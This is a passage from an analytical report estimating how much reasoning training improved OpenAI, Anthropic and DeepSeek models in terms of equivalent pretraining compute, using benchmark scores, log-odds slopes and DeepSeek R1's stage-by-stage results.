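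The remedy is to separate the effect of compute from that of methods before measuring the slope. Mertens and colleagues do this with a regression that gives each developer and each release period its own starting level. They leave out reasoning models and correct the scores for guessing. Their slope on MMLU-Pro is 0.79, which would make a rise from 50% to 76% in corrected scores a 29-fold gain. This slope doesn't transfer directly to GPQA Diamond, which is a different test. But the slopes for the Llama 3.1 models, which share roughly the same methods, are also all below 1.2, and a slope of about 1.2 is needed to convert o1's improvement on GPQA Diamond into the ninefold gain that Epoch AI reports. A lower slope implies a larger gain, so this supports Epoch AI's suspicion that its estimate is too low, at least on GPQA Diamond.

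The amount of post-training the baseline models have had also matters. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits sigmoids to the best scores that developers reach after post-training at each level of pretraining compute. It reports that models that have only been pretrained already score close to this boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5. If the baseline curve were fitted to such models, the gain attributed to reasoning RL would therefore include the improvement in mathematics that comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Using only instruction-tuned models as the baseline avoids most of this problem.

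### Leaked questions and runs that could not exist

Epoch AI also warns that some of its scores may be contaminated, meaning that the training data included test questions or their answers. Contamination would make the CEG too small if the newer and larger base models had seen more of the questions, because the curve would then be too steep. It would make the CEG too large if the reasoning model had practised on near-copies of the test problems, because its score would be too high. Published scores alone aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

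The reasoning model also usually scores higher than any model on the curve, so the curve has to be extrapolated. In the example, the best Llama reached 51%. Extending the three-model curve to 76% gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 33 times what Meta used for its largest model, but the data don't show whether the curve keeps its shape that far. OpenAI's models allow a rough check. GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that Epoch AI believes OpenAI trained on more compute than GPT-4o, still ranks below o1 on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. If OpenAI published the training compute of both GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, their ratio would give a rough lower bound on the gain without extrapolation.

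Training text would also run short. Developers get the most from a given amount of compute by increasing model size and training text in roughly equal proportion, so 33 times the compute requires nearly six times the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, that means increasing the text from 15.6 trillion tokens to about 90 trillion. A gain of 1,000 would require almost 500 trillion. Epoch AI notes that a developer could make up the difference with synthetic text, but that this would probably change how scores respond to compute. A CEG of that size can still be used to rank enhancements, but the laboratory could not have bought that much pretraining instead, so the net gain is no longer a guide to how it should have spent its budget.

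### Indices that pool many benchmarks

Single tests are noisy and soon saturate, which makes it attractive to combine them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their model predicts each score from the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty:

score = σ(α (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the standard sigmoid and α is a slope specific to each benchmark. Easy benchmarks distinguish between weak models and hard benchmarks distinguish between strong ones, so the scale extends well beyond the useful range of any single benchmark. The fit doesn't use training compute, so researchers can compare capability with compute afterwards.

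Ho and colleagues made that comparison within each of three Llama generations, where Meta had kept the training recipe the same. Capability rose by 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), with a mean of 0.168. They give GPT-4o a capability of 1.77 and o1, at its high setting, 2.28. Dividing the gap of 0.51 by the mean slope gives a pooled CEG of e^3.04, or about 21. The CEG is 13 with the steepest slope and 70 with the shallowest. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the shallowest slope, from Llama 3.1, but found no strong reason to exclude it.

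The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a rescaled and regularly updated version of the same scale. According to Epoch AI, it now draws on 59 benchmarks and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI says the absolute values mean nothing on their own, but a 10-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) assumes the index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. Epoch AI lists the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.4 and o1 at 142.7, a 13.3-point difference that corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 8.

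Two versions of the same index give compute-equivalent gains of 8 and 21 for the same pair of models, mostly because their slopes differ. Pooling benchmarks makes the scores steadier, but there are still few model families with known compute. Even with pooling, the 90% interval for GPT-4o spans six ECI points, which is a factor of about 2.6 in compute. The scores also depend on the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues say that their mix probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, where o1 improved most, and that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. All of these figures also include whatever o1 gained from thinking longer.

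Nobody appears to have used a pooled index to isolate the effect of reasoning training in units of compute. The nearest attempts plot capability against release date. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models best predicted progress on three of four measures. The line for reasoning models had a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. On the ECI, the leading reasoning models have gained 14 points a year and the leading non-reasoning models 6. But Epoch AI acknowledges that developers adopted heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more inference compute within the same few months, so a trend line can't separate their effects. The timing is also a problem, because when Ho and colleagues searched their own index for an acceleration, the best-fitting break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released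 its first reasoning model.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) attempts to separate gains from reasoning and gains in base capability directly. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR of how long human experts take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It treats each model's horizon as a base capability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, with both following sigmoids over time. The data covered only 15 models, and a single sigmoid with no reasoning term fitted the same horizons more closely, although the two fits were not strictly comparable. The data therefore don't require the split, and the boost can't be converted into FLOP because it is fitted against date rather than compute.

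Gains can also be measured against the spread of human ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that ten times the effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) moves a model up by about one standard deviation among human professionals. The estimate rests largely on how much better GPT-4 did than GPT-3.5 in exams that people also sit, and it has what the essay calls "huge error bars". On competitive programming and AIME, o1-preview, o1 and o3 are each about one standard deviation apart. Each step would therefore equal about a tenfold increase in effective compute, but the essay also uses these steps as evidence for its conversion rate, so they aren't an independent measurement.

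Controlled experiments avoid much of this guesswork, because researchers can vary pretraining compute while keeping the recipe fixed, then apply the same reinforcement learning to every model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does this with 36 runs.

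## OpenAI's o1 and o3 compared with GPT-4o

Only OpenAI could run an experiment like that on o1, and it has not published the model's training compute or named its base model. Everyone else has to work from benchmark scores. The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who concluded in August 2025 that reasoning training had improved OpenAI's models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

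### The tenfold estimate

Ho and Berg applied the curve fitting described above to the three benchmarks with the most data: GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, a mathematics test that imitates the AIME. Their base model was the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is instruction-tuned. They compared it with o1-preview (the early version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024), o1 at its medium and high thinking-time settings, and o3 at its high setting. They had no Mock AIME score for o1 at the high setting, which left eleven comparisons.

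Only one of the eleven compute-equivalent gains is given as a figure, about 9 for o1 at the high setting on GPQA Diamond. The others are shown on a chart. The gains are described as lying between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10. For OpenAI's models, the gain was larger on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5.

That is a very wide range. A gain of 1 would mean that reasoning training added nothing. A gain of 100 would mean that a non-reasoning model needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute to match the reasoning model's performance, if GPT-4o was trained with the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI lists for it. That is eight times the compute listed for xAI's Grok-3, the largest training run on the same list.

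The second case is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer directly or use "extended thinking" to reason at length, up to a chosen token limit. Ho and Berg compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first without extended thinking and then with three different limits. The gains were similar to those for OpenAI's models, and Ho and Berg attributed them about equally to the training and the extended thinking. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the gain on Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond. Unlike OpenAI's models, Claude gained more on MATH Level 5 than on Mock AIME.

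This estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added. The evidence is that Anthropic calls the newer model without extended thinking an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". An upgrade could also include better data or more pretraining, and the estimate would then attribute those gains to reasoning training as well. Epoch AI's best guesses for the two models' training compute are almost the same, at 3.6 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the second is too uncertain to rule out more pretraining, since it could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

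Epoch AI inferred the compute of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from their benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models whose compute it knew. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If Ho and Berg used the same estimates, their curves partly reproduce Epoch AI's, and the agreement between the OpenAI and Claude results is weaker evidence than it looks.

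Ho and Berg also write that reasoning training was plausibly a larger advance than the Transformer or the mixture-of-experts design, "at least on these benchmarks". I doubt the comparison with the Transformer, even with that limit. Researchers usually measure gains from new architectures by how well a model predicts text, which reasoning RL isn't meant to improve, rather than by test scores. The experiments in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, for example, measure the gain as the extra compute a small GPT-2 would need to reach the same prediction error without the improvement.

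The Transformer's advantage also grows with scale. In the experiments mentioned earlier, it had already reached 26-fold at about a billionth of the compute used for GPT-4o, so at GPT-4o's scale it is probably far more than tenfold. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost*, which summarises that research, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations whose advantage grows with scale.

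*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects to converting such gains into compute equivalents at all, and lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards among changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". That objection seems too strong for a single test, where the conversion at least has a clear meaning, but it is fair when applied to quoting one multiplier for a whole model.

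### Which model was the base?

The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis has twice named GPT-4o as the base model, without giving a source either time. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, mention in passing that OpenAI made o1 by running reinforcement learning on GPT-4o. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, say the same of o3 and the GPT-5 series. Ho and Berg call o3 and GPT-4o their most speculative pair, and think it very possible that o3 was based on GPT-4.1, a better non-reasoning model that OpenAI released two days before o3 in April 2025.

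Public evidence is mixed on whether o3 came from a new pretraining run. OpenAI's *o1* model page gives a training-data cutoff of 1 October 2023, while its *o3* page gives 1 June 2024, the same month as for GPT-4.1. OpenAI also lists o3 at the price it set for GPT-4.1, $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. But in January 2025 OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024, according to release notes quoted in Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025), so a later cutoff doesn't prove that there was a new pretraining run.

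GPT-4.1 may not have had a new pretraining run either. An OpenAI developer said in a 2025 interview that the full-size GPT-4.1 reused an older pretrained model, and that the changes came in later stages of training. The developer did not name the older model, but GPT-4o is the obvious candidate.

OpenAI may have built two versions of o3 on different base models. The version it announced in December 2024 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, but the released version scored 83.4% at its high setting. In a paper on programming contests, OpenAI also treats problems from late 2023 as newer than o3's training data, which cannot be true of a model whose data runs to June 2024.

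The result depends heavily on the choice of base. The table below applies the log-odds formula to the GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of tests and results, using a slope of 1.2, which roughly reproduces Ho and Berg's ninefold gain. GPT-4o has two columns because its score depends on how its answers are extracted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, it scores about 46% when a pattern-matching rule extracts them and about 54% when a language model does.

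| Reasoning model and its score | Gain over GPT-4o at 46% | Gain over GPT-4o at 54% | Gain over GPT-4.1 at 66.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 73.3% | 9 | 5 | – |
| o1, 75.7% | 12 | 6.5 | – |
| o3 at its high setting, 83.4% | 30 | 16 | 6 |

o3's compute-equivalent gain is 16x or 30x over GPT-4o and 6x over GPT-4.1. The remaining factor of 2.7 or 5 comes from GPT-4.1 being a better base model than GPT-4o. A shallower slope raises all these figures, but the gain over GPT-4o is still larger. With a slope of 0.9, o3's gain is 41x over GPT-4o at 54% and 11x over GPT-4.1.

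GPT-4.1's score is fairly reliable. OpenAI found that the method of extracting answers changed the score by less than one point, and *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade* quotes a result of 67% from Epoch AI's own test. But GPT-4.1 might have learned some of its reasoning from the output of earlier reasoning models. If so, using it as the baseline would understate the gain from reinforcement learning.

The choice of base model also affects how to interpret the improvement from o1 to o3. OpenAI reported ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which Epoch AI takes to mean compute for reasoning training. If GPT-4o is the base of both models, o3's gain on GPQA Diamond is about two and a half times o1's, so the additional reinforcement learning seems to have helped substantially. If GPT-4.1 is the base of o3, o3's gain is no larger than o1's, and its higher science score could come entirely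 from the base model.

A smaller uncertainty for o1 is which version of GPT-4o to use as the base. OpenAI released the November 2024 version two months after o1-preview, so o1-preview cannot have been trained from it, although the two probably share a pretrained model. The November version also scores lower on MATH than the August version (68.5% compared with 75.9%, according to OpenAI), so using it as the base makes the mathematics gains look larger.

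### GPT-4.5 as a direct check

These estimates can be checked against a real model, GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) calls it the company's largest chat model so far and says it doesn't think before it responds. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* says it builds on GPT-4o and scales pretraining further. Wherever o1 beats GPT-4.5, the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's is the rough lower bound on o1's gain mentioned above.

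OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-4o, but Epoch AI has estimated the inputs. For GPT-4.5, it assumes that 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days at 30% of their peak speed, which gives 0.9 × 10²⁶ to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For GPT-4o, it assumes 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The ratio between the geometric midpoints of these ranges is about 9, but the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 43 within the ranges.

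A ratio near ten also fits OpenAI's stated aim. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" after GPT-4, which used about as much compute as GPT-4o. Epoch AI's longer list of models implies a ratio of only 1.7, but Epoch inferred both models' compute from benchmark scores, so using that ratio to convert benchmark scores into compute would be circular.

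GPT-4.5 may be a fair basis for comparison even though many people found it disappointing. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted curves to eight Llama 3 models and used them to predict the scores of a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the predictions. Tmychow attributes the disappointment to the many improved models OpenAI had released since GPT-4.

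OpenAI's published scores, in per cent, are as follows. Both o1 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, are at their high settings.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| Aider polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
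| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming jobs, by value) | 32.6 | 37.3 | 32.1 | 18.0 |
| OpenAI's hard instruction-following test | 29.2 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 50.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.8 | 62.5 | 42.6 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.5, which had more pretraining than GPT-4o, came close to o1 in science and general knowledge. It closed between 70% and 80% of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on GPQA Diamond, depending on which GPT-4o score is right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 90.8% to o1's 91.8%. It fell well short of o1 in competition mathematics, where it closed less than 40% of the gap, and on COLLIE, a test of writing text that obeys exact constraints, where it scored 72.3% to o1's 95.3%.

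GPT-4.5 was better than o1 at following hard instructions and at SWE-Lancer, where o1 did no better than GPT-4o. Its biggest lead was 20 points, on SimpleQA. That makes sense because short factual questions mostly test what a model has stored in its weights, and thinking for longer will not recover a fact it never learned.

The coding results are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI reported o3-mini's score on SWE-bench Verified as 49.3% in the GPT-4.1 announcement and 61% in the GPT-4.5 announcement, which used the best internal results. GPT-4.1 scores 54.6%, well above o1, without long reasoning. OpenAI trained GPT-4.1 with a focus on coding, which evidently helped more on this test than o1's reasoning did.

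The scores can also be turned into gains. If GPT-4.5 used X times as much compute as GPT-4o, the slope between those two models gives

CEG = X^(o1's rise in log-odds / GPT-4.5's rise in log-odds)

with both rises measured from GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, starting from 54%, the rises are 0.98 for o1 and 0.66 for GPT-4.5. The exponent is 1.47, so a value of 10 for X gives a gain of 30. This is what the formula gives for five of the tests:

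| Test | Gain for o1 if X is 5 | If X is 10 | If X is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 34 | 160 | 710 |
| Aider polyglot | 12 | 33 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond | 11 | 30 | 82 |
| Hard instruction following | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| SimpleQA | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, since the slope is based on only two models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 announcement lists GPT-4o's AIME score as 9.3% instead of 13.1%, and this change alone cuts the middle AIME figure from 160 to 85. The differences between the rows are more reliable. A poor estimate of GPT-4.5's compute doesn't explain them, because changing X moves every row in the same direction.

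The estimate of o1's gain is biased in both directions. OpenAI says that GPT-4.5 also benefited from innovations in architecture and optimization, and that its training used data derived from smaller models. If some of that data came from reasoning models, GPT-4.5's scores don't reflect pretraining alone. Both effects make the slope too steep and o1's gain too small. But GPT-4.5 also seems to have had less training in mathematics than it could have benefited from. GPT-4.1 scores 48.1% on AIME, 11 points more than GPT-4.5, and is almost certainly a much smaller model. OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens for it, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5 (Willison 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). With GPT-4.1's later training, GPT-4.5 might have scored much higher in mathematics, which would make o1's gain on AIME look smaller.

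Ho and Berg's figure of 9 seems somewhat low for GPQA Diamond. o1 scored six points higher than a model that probably had about nine or ten times the compute of GPT-4o, and the slopes in the previous section also suggest a larger gain. A gain between 10 and 30 seems more likely to me, including any contribution from o1's longer thinking. The gain was probably higher still in competition mathematics, and it was close to 1 for factual recall.

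Some OpenAI staff have described far larger gains. In a January 2025 talk transcribed on Thompson's (2024) regularly updated page about o3, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said a colleague had described o1 as "almost like a portal to GPT-7 or GPT-8", built on a pretrained model of GPT-4's scale. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI historically used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation, so a GPT-7 would mean a millionfold gain over GPT-4. Even the AIME row, with the highest value of X, is less than a thousandth of that.

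### The estimate in late 2026

These measurements all cover models from 2024 and 2025, and the benchmarks they use leave little room for improvement. GPQA Diamond is saturated, as noted above. o3 scored 98.1% on a 500-problem version of MATH, and its December 2024 preview missed only one of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Repeating the estimate for a current model would require harder tests on which non-reasoning models still score well above zero.

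They would also need those non-reasoning models, and OpenAI is withdrawing the old ones. It scheduled GPT-4.5 for removal from its API, the service through which developers use its models, on 14 July 2025. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, but left the API unchanged at the time.

Later work has mostly reused the tenfold figure or measured something else. Epoch AI used it in September 2025 to explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. In its illustration, about $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training match the performance of $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. Epoch AI calls the saving a rough estimate from limited data and says its size depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's 2026 trend lines, described above, measure the pace of improvement, not a gain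 in compute. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates how quickly the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen, but does not separate reasoning training from other improvements. In the comments, readers disagree about whether such a comparison should include models that do more reasoning at run time.

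## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, are the best documented case because DeepSeek has named their base model and released the weights, whereas outsiders have to guess at o1's base model. R1-Zero and R1 share one architecture and one pretraining run with V3-Base and V3. V3 is the chat model that DeepSeek made from V3-Base in December 2024 using supervised fine-tuning and some reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also published R1's scores at every stage of its training.

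Discussions of R1 often merge two comparisons. Comparing V3-Base with R1-Zero isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, but V3-Base is poor at answering benchmark questions, so the gain looks large. Comparing V3 with R1 uses two finished assistants, but R1's training also included supervised stages. DeepSeek built both V3 and R1 from V3-Base, rather than building R1 from V3, so the difference between them comes from two kinds of post-training.

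### Reinforcement learning alone

In DeepSeek's tests, R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score, averaged over 16 attempts per problem, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over 64 attempts per problem gives 86.7%.

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, gives a final score of 71.0% instead of 77.9%, probably because of the limit on response length. The charts in that version cover about 8,000 steps, and the score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit at step 8,200. If 71.0% was the score just before the change, about 7 of the 62 points gained came in the last fifth of the run, when the model could write longer responses.

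Answers had been growing long before that, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", which became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common only after step 8,000. Most of the improvement on AIME had probably happened by then, so the much-quoted habit of writing "wait" can't account for it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), a re-evaluation of publicly released reasoning models, supports this. It found that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B made a very large gain in mathematics from reinforcement learning while writing "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

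The improvement came mainly on hard problems. On the MATH dataset, R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% accuracy on the three easiest levels and stayed there. Its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5.

Outside mathematics, the effect of reinforcement learning alone was uneven. The MMLU score rose from 87.1% for V3-Base to 88.8% for R1-Zero, and the MMLU-Pro score rose from 64.4% to 68.9%. The score on SimpleQA, which tests short factual questions, rose from 20.1% to 30.3%. The score on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model follows explicit formatting instructions, fell from 58.6% to 46.6%. Some of these pairs are not strictly comparable. On MMLU-Pro, for example, the prompt included five solved examples for V3-Base and none for R1-Zero.

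### Why 15.6% is a low starting point

V3-Base had learned only to continue text. The prompt for R1-Zero describes a conversation in which an assistant puts its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and a model without instruction tuning may not follow that format. It can fail a problem it is able to solve because it rambles or never states an answer. Part of the rise from 15.6% therefore reflects learning to give answers in the expected form.

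*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes an experiment that gave six base models questions without a prompt template. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer, and the researchers called it a "nearly pure base model". Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models were the most likely to answer.

V3-Base's AIME score of 15.6% was decent for 2024, when two finished chat models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 9.3% and 16.0%. But fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand worked solutions, the first step in making R1, raised its score to 59.0% before any further reinforcement learning. Those solutions came largely from R1-Zero, so V3-Base picked up some of what R1-Zero had learned, but a few thousand examples can't have taught it much new mathematics.

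Any compute-equivalent gain (CEG) depends heavily on the starting point. At a slope of 1.2, R1-Zero's CEG is 11 times larger when measured from 15.6% on AIME than from V3's score of 39.2%.

The prompt alone can make as much difference. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Qwen2.5-32B scores 10.8% on MATH-500 (500 problems from the MATH collection) with Open-Reasoner-Zero's template and 35.8% with the template for DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of the same model. Open-Reasoner-Zero ends at 91.4%. At the same slope, starting from 10.8% rather than 35.8% would multiply Open-Reasoner-Zero's CEG by about 19, even though the starting weights are identical.

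### What each stage of R1 added

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek designed R1 to fix this and to make a better general assistant. The pipeline has four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek collected correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. Fine-tuning V3-Base on a few thousand of these produced a checkpoint called Dev1.
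2. **Reasoning RL.** DeepSeek trained Dev1 much as it had trained R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. The result was Dev2.
3. **Rejection sampling and fine-tuning.** The model from stage 2 wrote several answers to each question, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions. It then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set to make Dev3.
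4. **Second RL stage.** DeepSeek trained Dev3 on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests, using reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness. This produced R1.

DeepSeek's scores after each stage are below. They are percentages, except for Codeforces, a programming-contest site whose ratings work like those in chess.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
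| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

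The cold start made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but worse at mathematics. DeepSeek attributes the decline in mathematics to the small number of cold-start examples. With reinforcement learning, the model then recovered 15 points on AIME and gained 19 on Aider, while its IF-Eval score hardly changed.

Dev3 is the most informative checkpoint because DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base to train it, so it contains none of the weight changes that reinforcement learning had made in Dev2. It learned to reason entirely by imitating Dev2's correct answers, yet scored four points higher than Dev2 on AIME. Ordinary fine-tuning could evidently transfer most of what reinforcement learning had produced to a fresh copy of the base model. The software-engineering examples in the new data also helped raise the Aider score by another 19 points.

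The last stage mainly improved general helpfulness, raising the AlpacaEval score by 25 points. DeepSeek calls the gains in mathematics and code at this stage marginal. That is fair for AIME and LiveCodeBench, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points, more than at any earlier stage.

R1-Zero still outscores R1 by four points on GPQA Diamond and by nine points on CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad for high-school students (88.1% against 78.8%). R1's scores therefore understate what reinforcement learning alone achieved on these two tests. DeepSeek acknowledges that human ideas of good reasoning may limit the potential of R1-Zero's unedited reasoning.

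### V3 and R1 side by side

| Test | V3 | R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | +40.6 |
| CNMO 2024 | 43.2 | 78.8 | +35.6 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | +7.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 | +29.7 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 | +895 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 42.0 | 49.2 | +7.2 |
| Aider polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 | +3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | +12.4 |
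| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | +8.1 |
| MMLU | 88.5 | 90.8 | +2.3 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | +5.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 | −4.3 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 |

R1's gains over V3 are very large in competition mathematics and contest programming, moderate in science and, as with o1, small in factual recall. R1 does slightly worse than V3 at following format instructions and at Chinese factual questions. V3 was already near the ceiling on MATH-500, so R1 could gain only seven points there, but in log-odds that gain is about two and a half times the one on GPQA Diamond.

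Performance improved much less on software engineering than on contest programming. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because checking a fix to a real program takes a long time, which slows training. The small gain therefore reflects what DeepSeek trained on more than what the method can do.

Leaked test questions don't seem to explain R1's lead. DeepSeek removed training text that shared any run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but it says paraphrased questions could have remained. On AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release, R1 solved an average of 75% of the 15 problems and V3 solved 22%, a wider gap than on the 2024 problems.

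The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes tests that limited V3 to 8,192 tokens per answer, while R1 could use 32,768. V3's scores on AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are identical in the V3 and R1 papers, so DeepSeek probably reused the earlier results. Some of R1's advantage on the hardest problems may come from its higher limit.

### Why Epoch AI did not calculate a gain

Epoch AI converted the scores of o1 and Claude into compute but declined to do so for R1, partly because it had too few DeepSeek models to fit a curve. A line through only V2 and V3 would be too steep, because V3 had better data and a better design as well as roughly three times V2's pretraining compute. DeepSeek reports GPQA Diamond scores of 35.3% for V2 and 59.1% for V3, which give a slope of about 1.9. With that slope, the estimated gain from V3 to R1 would be only twofold.

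V3 had also already learned from an earlier R1. DeepSeek used an internal version of R1, which according to Epoch AI it had built on the older V2.5, to generate V3's fine-tuning data for mathematics, contest programming and logic puzzles. The internal model was accurate, but its answers were too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained a specialist model for each subject on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's answers, and then with reinforcement learning. The specialists learned to combine R1's checking and reflection with a more concise style, and DeepSeek trained V3 on their best answers.

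After DeepSeek trained V2.5 on data from R1, V2.5's MATH-500 score rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and its average answer nearly doubled in length, from 769 tokens to 1,510. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 31.1% to 37.4% with hardly any extra length. If V3 gained as much in log-odds as V2.5 did, it would have scored about 84.5% on MATH-500 without the R1 data, instead of 90.2%. At a slope of 1.2, a CEG calculated from V3 to R1 on that test would then be too small by a factor of 2.7. V3's actual benefit could have been larger or smaller, since DeepSeek adjusted the method to keep V3's answers short.

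V3 also influenced R1. R1's training set includes examples from V3's fine-tuning data, and DeepSeek used V3 to rewrite some of R1's cold-start solutions and judge some of its answers. Epoch AI adds that R1's supervised stages might not count as reasoning training. R1-Zero avoids most of these problems because DeepSeek did not deliberately add synthetic text to V3-Base's pretraining data, but its gain has to be measured from V3-Base, which could barely attempt the test questions.

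### What a borrowed slope would give

Nobody has measured how DeepSeek's own scores change with compute alone, so this report calculates the gains below using slopes from other model families. The results show the rough size of the gain but are not estimates for DeepSeek. GPQA Diamond is the best test for this because V3 and R1 both score well above chance and well below the ceiling. The first slope below roughly reproduces Epoch AI's ninefold gain for o1, and the other two come from the Llama 3.1 models.

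| Slope k | V3 to R1 (59.1% to 71.5%) | V3 to R1-Zero (59.1% to 75.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 0.86 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 0.68 | 6.5 | 14 |

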